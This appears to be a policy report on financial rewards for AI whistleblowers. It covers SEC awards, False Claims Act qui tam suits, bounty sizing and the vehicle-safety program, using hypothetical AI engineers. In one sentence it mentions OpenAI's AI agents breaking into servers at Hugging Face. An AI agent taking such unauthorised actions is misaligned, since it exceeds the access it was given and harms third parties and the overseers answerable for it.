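The tip must lead to a successful case, either by prompting the SEC to open, reopen, or widen an investigation or by contributing significantly to one already under way. The case must also result in more than $1 million in sanctions, which include penalties, repayment of illegal gains, and interest.

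The SEC posts a notice on its website when a case passes that threshold. Ruth then has 90 days to claim an award, so she or her lawyer must watch for the notice. The deadline applies even when the agency is closed, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Staff evaluate her claim once all appeals in the case are over, and she has 60 days to contest their preliminary decision. Any SEC commissioner can then ask the full commission to review the outcome.

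The award is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be much less than it orders. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who won an award but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected anything. If the Justice Department or certain other authorities bring their own case based on Ruth's information, she can also receive 10–30% of what they collect, but the SEC's case must exceed $1 million first.

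### What three cases would pay

| Sanctions, fully collected | Possible award | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | None | The case is below the threshold |
| $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | $3 million, unless something counts against her |
| $200 million | $20 million to $60 million | The SEC chooses; 20% would be $40 million |

The $900,000 case could still lead to an award if the SEC brought another case over the same events. If the SEC obtained $200,000 from an executive in the second case, it would treat the two cases as one action worth $1.1 million and pay the whistleblower $110,000 to $330,000.

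A rule that took effect in December 2020 would help the whistleblower in the $10 million case. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30%. This applies only if the whistleblower gave more than limited help and did nothing that counts against her, such as a long delay in reporting. If the SEC collected only $4 million of the $10 million, she would normally receive $1.2 million.

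This presumption stops applying when collected sanctions exceed about $16.7 million, because 30% of that amount is $5 million. A whistleblower could therefore expect $4.8 million from a $16 million case but get as little as $2 million from a $20 million one.

In the $200 million case, several whistleblowers would have to share the same 10–30%. For an award, before tax and her lawyer's fee, to match the $4.2 million in equity that Ruth stands to lose, the SEC would need to collect $14 million if it paid her 30%, or $42 million if it paid her 10%.

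### What raises or lowers an award

The most important factor is usually how much the information helped the case. The SEC also considers how much the whistleblower assisted its staff, how serious the violation was, and whether she used her company's internal reporting system.

Two details in the rules could matter to AI employees. The SEC may consider "unique hardships" that someone suffered by reporting, which could include lost equity. It may also consider the danger that a violation posed to "investors or others", so a threat to public safety could raise the percentage. But neither factor can raise an award above 30%, and the SEC doesn't calculate or replace the lost equity.

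The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower took part in the violation, waited unreasonably long to report it, or obstructed an internal investigation. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for obstruction. An engineer who keeps quiet for a year so that more of her shares vest may get a smaller award.

The SEC may raise an award because it would otherwise be small, but since 2022 it has not been allowed to lower one for being large.

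### Who cannot collect

Only individuals can receive awards, so an outside evaluator such as METR could not claim one, although a member of its staff might. The program excludes employees of the SEC, other financial regulators, law enforcement agencies and foreign governments, and the close relatives of SEC staff. It also excludes anyone with a criminal conviction related to the case and, in almost all cases, anyone who knowingly lied to the SEC about it.

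Information that a lawyer learned from a client in confidence usually doesn't qualify for an award. Neither does information someone obtained in a way that a US court has found criminal. An employee who copies files to prove her case could therefore lose the award and face prosecution, so she should ask a lawyer what she may take.

Compliance staff, internal auditors and outside investigators normally can't collect an award for reporting what they learn in those roles. The same applies to directors and executives who hear of misconduct from someone else or through the company's reporting system, and to outside accountants who discover it while auditing the company. Without these limits, people whose job is to fix problems internally could profit by reporting them to the SEC instead.

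These people can qualify under three main exceptions. The first two apply if they reasonably believe that a report is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The third applies 120 days after they reported the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. Auditors of financial statements face further restrictions.

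It is unclear how these rules apply to AI safety staff. Compliance probably isn't the main duty of an engineer like Ruth, who tests what models can do. It might be for someone who checks whether the company follows its published safety framework, especially in California, where following the framework is now a legal duty. If a release is a week away, 120 days may be much too long for that person to wait. The first exception covers harm to "financial interest or property", so a danger to the public's lives would also have to threaten the company's or investors' money to qualify.

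### Where the money comes from

The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, not from compensation for harmed investors. When the fund falls below $300 million, the SEC can add money collected from sanctions that it hasn't set aside for victims.

The fund started fiscal year 2025 with about $362 million and ended it with $319 million. It paid whistleblowers $170 million that year, much of it for awards from earlier years. The SEC granted only about $60 million in new awards during the year.

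### Tips and awards since 2024

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The 2024 figures in the table come from the National Law Review and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Recipients | Total awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
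| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC counts someone who wins two awards in separate orders as two recipients. Orrick (2026) reports a larger figure for 2025, 53,753, which covers tips, complaints and referrals of every kind.

In 2024 there was one award recipient for about every 530 tips, though the other tips weren't necessarily false. Two people sent about 14,000 of that year's tips and everyone else sent about 11,000, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* In 2025 the same two people sent about 12,000, while tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000.

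Even without those two people, the ratio would be misleading. The 2024 awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, while many good tips from 2024 were still under investigation. A true tip can also earn no award because it concerns something lawful, duplicates what the SEC already knows, or leads to a fine below $1 million. Some people with a good claim may miss the 90-day deadline. To measure how many reports are false, someone would have to check a sample of tips.

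In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. Some of the people it denied repeatedly file claims in cases they have no real link to, so the rate for serious claimants is probably higher. The SEC permanently barred five people from the program that year.

### How long whistleblowers wait

The SEC's 2025 report gives no waiting times. The fixed periods in the rules add up to about six months if a whistleblower contests the preliminary decision, but staff have no deadline for evaluating her claim. Before that, the SEC must finish its investigation, which commonly takes around two years, and a lawsuit with appeals can add several more. Ruth could not rely on an award to pay her rent after being fired.

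The SEC has tried to shorten the queue by rejecting weak claims through a faster procedure, which it used 198 times in 2025. But it lost 17% of its staff that year, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm. Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren proposed a bill in 2025 that would generally require the SEC to make a first decision on a claim within a year of the filing deadline.

Short-term figures can make the program look better or worse than it is. The Whistleblower Network News article *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. Yet the SEC granted more awards that fiscal year than in either of the previous two.

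### Discretion and a few very large awards

Critics also object to how much freedom the SEC has in setting awards. In the $200 million case, it could choose any sum between $20 million and $60 million. A whistleblower can ask a federal court to review a denial, but not the size of an award within the legal range. The SEC redacts its orders to protect whistleblowers, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare its decisions.

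The 2020 presumption and the 2022 ban on cutting large awards have removed some of this discretion. Outten & Golden find that the SEC has become more predictable in evaluating claims. Smoak thinks it has become "more stingy", though still supportive of the program. Both firms represent whistleblowers. So does Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, who saw reason for "cautious optimism" in the 2025 figures, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

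Awards may stay small even if the SEC is generous, because its cases are producing less money. The SEC (2026) reports that it obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal year 2026, but a court treated $235 million of that as already paid in another case. The remaining $860 million compares with about $2.7 billion the year before on a similar basis. Even if every 2026 case had come from a whistleblower and the SEC had collected every dollar, awards at 30% would have totaled $258 million, not counting other agencies' cases. The SEC awarded $600 million in 2023, according to Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026).

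A few people receive much of the money. Two whistleblowers shared about $98 million in 2024, or 38% of that year's total. A single award of more than $50 million in April 2026 made up about a third of the 2026 total. By August, when the Whistleblower Network News criticised the uneven distribution, the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people. Excluding the largest award, the average was about $1.6 million.

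Some concentration of award money is unavoidable when awards are a percentage of sanctions and a few sanctions are very large. It can also be useful, since a large award may persuade a well-paid executive to report. But it makes the average award a poor guide to what an employee deciding whether to risk her job is likely to receive.

### When an AI danger becomes a securities violation

The SEC polices what companies tell investors and does not decide whether an AI model is safe to release. It can act if a company misleads investors about a danger that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

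| What the company does | Can the SEC probably act? |
|---|---|
| Tells investors that its safeguards work when its own tests show they don't | Yes, if the claim is material |
| Warns that thieves might steal a model after they have already stolen one | Yes, if the theft is material |
| Is private and says nothing about an incident | Only if the silence makes another statement misleading |
| Accurately describes a hazard and releases the model anyway | Probably not |

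Private companies are covered because the ban on securities fraud applies whenever someone buys or sells shares, including in a funding round or tender offer. Theranos, a private company, raised more than $700 million with false claims about its blood tests. But its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC in 2018 for a penalty of $500,000, so a tip that led only to that penalty would have earned no award.

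Ruth's main difficulty at a private company would be proving what the company told investors. She has the test results, but few engineers see the documents and presentations companies use to raise money.

This is much easier when the company is listed, because listed companies publish annual and quarterly reports that any employee can compare with what she knows. They must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident, generally within four business days of deciding that it is material. Anthropic now has these duties, but OpenAI does not.

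The rule on cybersecurity incidents concerns harm to the company's own systems and data, so it would cover a theft of model weights. It might not apply when a company's AI agents break into someone else's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A listed company might still have to tell investors about such a break-in if it exposed the company to large costs or made earlier statements misleading.

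A general warning to investors doesn't protect a company that knows the problem has already occurred. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for saying that its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. That payment could have supported a whistleblower award of $10 million to $30 million.

If Ruth's company instead tells investors that users can bypass its safeguards and cause severe damage, the public is in just as much danger, but the company hasn't misled investors. Unless it has broken another securities rule, Ruth has nothing to report to the SEC. The same can be true if the company says nothing about the danger. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements. The SEC therefore has more to check when a company makes detailed safety promises than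 when it makes none.

Even a successful case about security may be too small for an award. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies for playing down how a hack of the software firm SolarWinds had affected them. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Only the Unisys fine was above the $1 million threshold on its own. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself in November 2025, after a judge dismissed most of it.

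By contrast, the award of more than $50 million in April 2026 came from a case in which a company had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Awards are capped at 30% of the sanctions collected, which implies that the sanctions in this case came to at least $167 million. Ruth could receive a similar award only if her company's false safety claim led to penalties or repayments on that scale, regardless of how many people the model put at risk.

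## How the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers who sue

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish dishonest military suppliers, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. This procedure is called qui tam, and the person who sues is called the relator. An SEC whistleblower, by contrast, can collect only if the agency chooses to bring a case. Relators have received almost $10 billion since October 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*.

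### From sealed complaint to payment

The case must involve a false claim for federal money. The U.S. Code's *False claims* makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false request for payment, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a request. Recklessly ignoring the truth counts as knowing. A statement is material if it would tend to influence the decision to pay.

Suppose Ruth's company sells its model to a federal agency. The contract requires the company to test before each update whether users can make the model carry out cyberattacks, and to certify that the model passed. Ruth's tests show that the model failed, but the company sends the certificate and its invoices anyway. The U.S. Code would then apply as follows.

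1. *Filing.* Ruth's lawyer files a complaint in the government's name and gives the Justice Department substantially all of her important evidence. The court keeps the complaint under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it.
2. *Investigation.* The department has 60 days to investigate. A judge can extend this period for good cause, and extensions often add up to years.
3. *Joining or declining.* If the department joins, it runs the case and Ruth remains a party. It can settle or drop the case over her objection, after a court hearing. If it declines, she can run the case herself, though the department may still step in later.
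4. *Payment.* If the case succeeds, Ruth receives 15–25% of the proceeds when the department joined and 25–30% when it declined. The company also pays her reasonable legal fees.

Ruth's legal position is stronger under the False Claims Act than in the SEC program. The Act has no $1 million threshold, and a court can decide her share. Compliance staff and auditors, whom the SEC mostly excludes, can sue too. But staying anonymous would be much harder, because her name normally becomes public when the judge unseals the case.

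A relator needs to file first, because after that only the government can sue over the same facts. If the news media or a federal report has already revealed the fraud, the court will normally dismiss the suit unless the relator told the government first or adds important knowledge of her own. A relator who planned the fraud may get a smaller share, and one convicted of taking part gets nothing.

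The Act also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents, so it could cover Marta, the self-employed tester, as well as Ruth. The remedies, including double back pay, are much like those in S. 1792, and victims have three years to sue.

### What one recovery would pay

The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The U.S. Code (2020) sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and adjustments for inflation have raised it to roughly $14,000 to $28,000. If the agency lost $10 million and the company sent 50 false invoices, each with a $20,000 penalty, the company would owe $31 million.

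| | Justice Department joins | Justice Department declines |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the loss | $30 million | $30 million |
| Penalties | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total recovery | $31 million | $31 million |
| Ruth's share | $4.65 million to $7.75 million | $7.75 million to $9.3 million |

Before tax, either share would exceed the $4.2 million in equity that Ruth stands to lose. But the company would dispute the size of the agency's loss. If the model did most of what the agency wanted, a court might put that loss at only $1 million. The total would then be $4 million, and Ruth would receive between $600,000 and $1.2 million. Most successful cases settle, often for about double the loss instead of triple.

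The formula is based on the government's money and leaves out the danger to everyone else. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, so almost the whole recovery would come from penalties. For a single false invoice, a relator's share could hardly exceed $8,400, however dangerous the model was.

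### False claims about safety and security

In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case much like Ruth's. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with security flaws in their software, while falsely stating that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. No court decided whether the allegations were true. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who had filed a qui tam suit, received $1.9 million, or about 19% of the settlement.

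The department said Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had hacked the machines. By that reasoning, Ruth could sue before any cyberattack happened, but she would need to show that the company lied about the tests and that the lie mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

The Act could apply to several frontier companies, since in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But suppose Ruth's company has a contract that doesn't mention cyberattacks, and the company has told the agency nothing about them. Ruth then discovers that the model can help users shut down power grids. This may be far more dangerous than a failed test, but she has no case under the Act because the company hasn't lied to get paid. A false safety claim on the company's website wouldn't help her either, unless it influenced the agency's decision to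 buy or pay.

In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a request for payment can be misleading if it describes what the supplier provided but hides the breach of an important requirement. A company that skipped a required safety test and sent an invoice without mentioning this might therefore be liable. But the court also said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of the breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that badly wants a powerful model could weaken Ruth's case by continuing to pay for it.

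Government buyers can make the Act more useful without new legislation. They can require specific safety tests and incident reports in AI contracts, state that payment depends on them, and require an executive to certify the results. A whistleblower would find it much harder to prove that a vague promise of "responsible AI" was false.

### Suing when the government declines

The whistleblower's right to continue the suit alone is the main thing qui tam adds to a program like the SEC's. An agency may decline a good case because it lacks staff or technical knowledge, or has other priorities.

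Ronald Streck's case against the drug maker Eli Lilly shows how much this right can be worth. He alleged that Lilly had misreported drug prices and so underpaid rebates to Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. The Justice Department declined to join, but Streck won before a jury, and in May 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's appeal, according to *Biding Time*, by the law firm Baker Donelson. The firm puts the judgment at about $220 million, which is higher than the figure in Bloomberg Government's *High Court Rejects Eli Lilly’s Challenge to $193 Million Award*. Even at $193 million, the minimum share of 25% would be about $48 million.

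Relators have also won declined cases about cybersecurity. Brian Markus, who had worked on security at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued in 2015, alleging that the company had misled the government about its compliance with cybersecurity rules. He took the case to trial without the department, and Aerojet settled for $9 million on the second day. Markus received $2.61 million, or 29%.

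Both men did far better than a typical relator in a declined case. The department has historically joined about a fifth to a quarter of qui tam suits, but the suits it joined have produced most of the money.

| | Department joined or otherwise pursued | Department declined |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements and judgments, 1986–2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Relators' awards, 1986–2025 | $8.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
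| Settlements and judgments, fiscal year 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| Relators' awards, fiscal year 2025 | $286 million | $44 million |

Two years, 2022 and 2025, account for 44% of the money recovered in declined cases, so a few large wins dominate the total. Many other relators probably recover little or nothing. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap exists because the department picks the strongest cases and how much because relators have fewer lawyers and weaker powers of investigation.

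TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from a group that promotes whistleblower suits, calls the $2.29 billion total for declined cases "impressive". But the group's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* warns that the year's totals include a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, that is on appeal and hasn't been paid. That verdict makes up about 70% of the total for declined cases. It helps explain why relators' awards in those cases came to only 2% of the recoveries, since the government pays awards out of money it has collected. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the appeals court that the verdict resulted from legal errors, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

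The government reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments across all False Claims Act cases in fiscal year 2025, and relators filed 1,297 new suits. Both were records, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care cases accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the settlements and judgments. Only 41 of the new suits mainly concerned the Defense Department, so a relator suing an AI company over a military contract would have far fewer recent cases to learn from than one suing a hospital.

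### When the government opposes the suit

A relator can pursue a case that an agency ignores, but not one that it opposes. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor running three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking trial rules and recommended pausing enrolment. On the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, Ventavia fired her for not being a "good fit".

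Jackson sued and eventually alleged that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data. The government first declined to join, then stepped in to have the suit dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026, in an opinion by Willett (2026), *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, so Jackson will receive no share of any recovery.

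Her case shows that a relator can do little once the government wants a suit to end, though the outcome doesn't establish whether her allegations were true. If the White House considered a company's model vital to national security, the Justice Department could probably have Ruth's suit dismissed in the same way.

Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The trial court concluded that she hadn't adequately alleged that she did anything the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. An AI employee like Ruth can reduce this risk by telling her company in writing that it is giving the government a false certificate to get paid, and not only that the model is dangerous.

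### Weak suits, secrecy and delay

Private suits can burden both the government and defendants even when the government doesn't join them. The Justice Department must investigate the complaints it receives, and it has less time for each now that filings are at a record high. A defendant may spend years and millions of dollars fighting a suit that the government didn't think worth joining. The defendant can recover its legal fees from the relator only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. Lawyers who get paid only when they win have a reason to reject weak cases, but the chance of a very large award can justify taking a case that will probably lose.

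The two sides can also disagree about which suits are abusive. WLF, a pro-business legal foundation, calls Streck a "serial relator" and points out that Lilly had repeatedly told the government how it was interpreting the pricing rules (WLF 2026). The jury and the appeals court still found against Lilly.

Secrecy is a bigger problem in a suit about an AI hazard than in one about overbilling. The seal keeps the company from learning about the investigation and destroying evidence, and it briefly protects the relator from retaliation. But other customers don't learn about the suit either, and the company can go on selling the model. The seal covers the lawsuit, so it doesn't normally stop Ruth from reporting the underlying danger to a safety regulator, but she should ask her lawyer how to do so without revealing the complaint.

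A qui tam case is also too slow to stop a release. Streck filed his suit in 2014, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Declines to Review $220 Million Drug Pricing Judgment* (2026), so he waited about 12 years for a final judgment. Markus waited seven years. An AI company would have replaced its model many times in that period.

### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

A pending case could end private suits under the Act, known as qui tam suits. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they submitted false diagnosis codes to increase payments from Medicare, the public health program for older people. The government declined to join. After several years of litigation, the defendants argued that qui tam suits violate Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers.

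They argued first that a relator is a federal "officer", whom the Appointments Clause requires to be properly appointed. Second, they argued that the president can't adequately supervise relators, despite being responsible under the Take Care Clause for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. Third, they argued that the Vesting Clause gives executive power to the president alone, so private people can't use it to enforce public law.

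In 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle accepted the first argument and dismissed the case. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026. LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) reproduces the opinion, in which the court reasoned that an officer must hold a continuing position and that a relator doesn't. Her role ends with her case, she gets no regular pay, and no successor takes over if she leaves. The court compared her to a surgeon who examined pension applicants as they came in, and who the Supreme Court ruled in 1879 was not an officer.

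The court left the other two arguments, which may be harder to answer, for Mizelle to decide. Some commentators and judges think the strongest objection concerns the president's control over enforcement, according to Mintz (2026). WLF makes this objection, describing relators as "self-appointed private citizens" who prosecute public rights for profit.

Defenders reply that the first Congresses passed qui tam laws, so the people who wrote the Constitution can hardly have thought it forbade them. They also point to the government's power to take over, settle or dismiss a suit. Jackson's defeat helps them, because the complaint that nobody controls relators is weaker when the government can easily end a case. But this defence also limits what qui tam can offer an AI whistleblower. Suits the government can't stop would be the most useful when it is unwilling to act, but they would also be the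 hardest to defend against a constitutional challenge.

Whistleblowers can still bring qui tam suits throughout the United States while the litigation continues. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the Justice Department is defending qui tam in a separate challenge in the Fifth Circuit, although some of that court's judges have expressed doubts. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit heard the Janssen appeal, which raises the same issue, in March 2026 and then sent the parties to a mediator.

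Nobody is publicly known to have asked the Supreme Court to review Zafirov. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). The court needs four votes to take a case (Arnold & Porter, 2026) and five to strike down qui tam. If it struck down qui tam, the Justice Department could still sue companies that defraud the government, but Ruth could no longer do it herself. A new AI law that relied on private suits would face the same risk, but the SEC program doesn't, because the agency brings its own cases.

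## Setting a bounty for AI hazards

The SEC and qui tam programs give whistleblowers a share of the money a company pays for breaking the law. A warning about an AI model may never lead to such a payment, either because the release is lawful or because the company acts on the warning. Suppose Ruth's company reads her report, fixes its safeguards and releases a safer model a month late. Nobody has been harmed and no regulator has a reason to impose a fine, so she would receive nothing, whereas she might have received millions if the company had ignored her and a disaster had followed.

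### Three bases for payment

A government could keep paying a *share of sanctions* and make more AI hazards illegal, so that more warnings lead to fines. The company at fault would then pay for the bounty, and the agency would need no new formula. But a company that fixes the problem as soon as someone reports it may still owe nothing.

A *fixed scale by severity* might pay $250,000 for a serious danger and $5 million for a catastrophic one, whether or not anyone broke the law. It can reward a warning that prevents harm. However, the agency then has to judge how bad the harm would have been, and two competent experts could rate the same test result differently.

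*Replacing the whistleblower's loss* avoids that judgement, because a grant letter and a share price are much easier to check than a forecast of a cyberattack. But the payment would then depend on the person's wealth, not on the value of the warning. For the same report, Ruth could receive $4.2 million, while Marta, the contractor with no shares, would receive only her lost fees. The payment would also leave whistleblowers no better off than before they reported.

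### What 30 past whistleblowers risked

The right size for a bounty depends on what whistleblowers stand to lose and how often they lose it. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields on the person, the organisation and what happened. They left a field blank where the evidence was thin, so they report many of their results as ranges, counting every unknown case as a "no" for the lower figure and a "yes" for the higher one.

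Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, but only four people used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so this figure doesn't show that bounties are ineffective. At least 47% were held back by social pressure, 43% by fear of retaliation and 40% by doubt that anyone would act on their report. A bounty does little to reduce that doubt unless the agency that pays it also investigates well.

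The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people who reported successfully and became well known, and leaves out those who kept quiet, whom a bounty is meant to persuade. Choosing famous cases probably distorts the retaliation rate too, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where the risks are unlike those at a software company. Even if the 30 cases were representative, they would be consistent with a true retaliation rate of anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

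Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would handle reports about AI:

- On money, they want whistleblowers to receive a large percentage of the sanction, and sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
- For protection, they want a ban on retaliation that the office enforces proactively, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence.
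- They would allow anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform, and require strong cybersecurity at the office.
- The office should have enough staff and money to process reports, publicise itself, earn trust through public endorsements, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30%, unless AI fines are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers. But the office they propose would deal with breaches of AI regulations, so someone who reported a lawful hazard would receive nothing even if the percentage were higher.

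Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and describe it as more theoretical than theirs. To set their award, they use an economic model by Yehonatan Givati, which finds that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain and the whistleblower's personal cost. A model like this can show whether an award should be higher or lower, but setting the amount requires numbers, and 30 famous cases provide only rough ones.

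### The break-even award

A whistleblower who thinks only about money breaks even when the chance of an award times its size covers the chance of retaliation times the loss. If p is the chance of an award, A its size, r the chance of retaliation and L the loss, then

p × A ≥ r × L, so A ≥ r × L ÷ p

Nina, a hypothetical engineer, would lose $2 million in equity if her company fired her in retaliation. She would keep the shares if it only harassed her, so the rate of unjust dismissal is a better measure of her risk than the rate of all retaliation. The table uses 25%, the middle of the range for unjust dismissal, and a pessimistic alternative of 60%, based on all kinds of retaliation.

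| Chance of an award | Award needed if the risk of loss is 25% | Award needed if the risk is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 million | $60 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $12 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $2.4 million |

The SEC granted awards to about 15% of claimants in 2025, and people can claim only after a case has succeeded. Someone still deciding whether to report therefore probably has a much lower than 15% chance of an award. A program that paid for every confirmed warning, without waiting for a fine, could get much closer to the bottom row.

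The basic rule leaves out delay and legal fees. If Nina waits five years for her money, discounts it at 8% a year and gives a third to her lawyer, the award has to rise from $5 million to $11 million.

It also gives losing a dollar the same weight as gaining one, which is unrealistic for someone with most of her wealth at stake. Suppose Nina has another $500,000 in savings. Economists often model caution with the logarithm of wealth, so halving a person's wealth is as bad as doubling it is good. Then, with a 25% risk of loss and an independent 10% chance of an award, she would need an award of about $90 million.

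If contract terms protect three-quarters of her equity, so that she can lose only $500,000, the same calculation gives an award of about $1.8 million. The exact figures depend on the model, but the required award falls regardless. A cautious person will accept a real chance of ruin for a small chance at a prize only if the prize is enormous, so protecting the equity first makes a bounty far cheaper.

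Moral motives, by contrast, lower the bounty needed. If giving the warning is worth $300,000 to Nina, the bounty has to cover only the remaining $200,000 of her expected $500,000 loss. With a 10% chance of an award, the basic rule then gives a bounty of $2 million instead of $5 million. Since most of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases had moral motives, many people would probably report for less than the table implies. Some researchers worry that payment weakens such motives, but experiments have had conflicting results, according to a literature review that Beri and Baker cite.

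### What a share of AI fines would pay

None of the main AI safety laws pays a bounty, but their maximum fines would cap a bounty set at 10–30% of the fine. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the limits the legislature first approved. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, 3% would be about $390 million.

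The last column shows how likely an award would have to be for Nina to break even, if she received 30% of the maximum fine and had a 25% risk of losing her $2 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | 10–30% of it | Chance of an award needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | Over 100%, so never enough |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | Over 100%, so never enough |
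| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 | 56% |
| EU AI Act, at $13 billion in revenue | $390 million | $39 million–$117 million | 0.4% |

In California, a prosecutor could add up several violations, and ten would support an award of up to $3 million. But a program that copied the SEC's threshold would pay nothing for a single violation, because the sanctions must total *more* than $1 million. The fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which took in $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

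The EU figure looks generous mainly because it assumes the maximum fine. If regulators imposed 1% of that, $3.9 million, a 30% bounty would be $1.17 million, and Nina would need a 43% chance of an award. American states would have to raise their fines before bounties set as a share of them could work.

### The vehicle-safety program and its Hyundai award

The closest existing program for physical danger covers cars. In 2015 the US Congress let the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, if these exceed $1 million. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers can qualify if they report a defect, or a breach of safety standards or reporting rules, that is likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

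Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, took internal documents to the agency in 2016 and said that the company was doing too little about an engine fault that could make cars stall or catch fire. Hyundai fired him later that year, accusing him of leaking company secrets.

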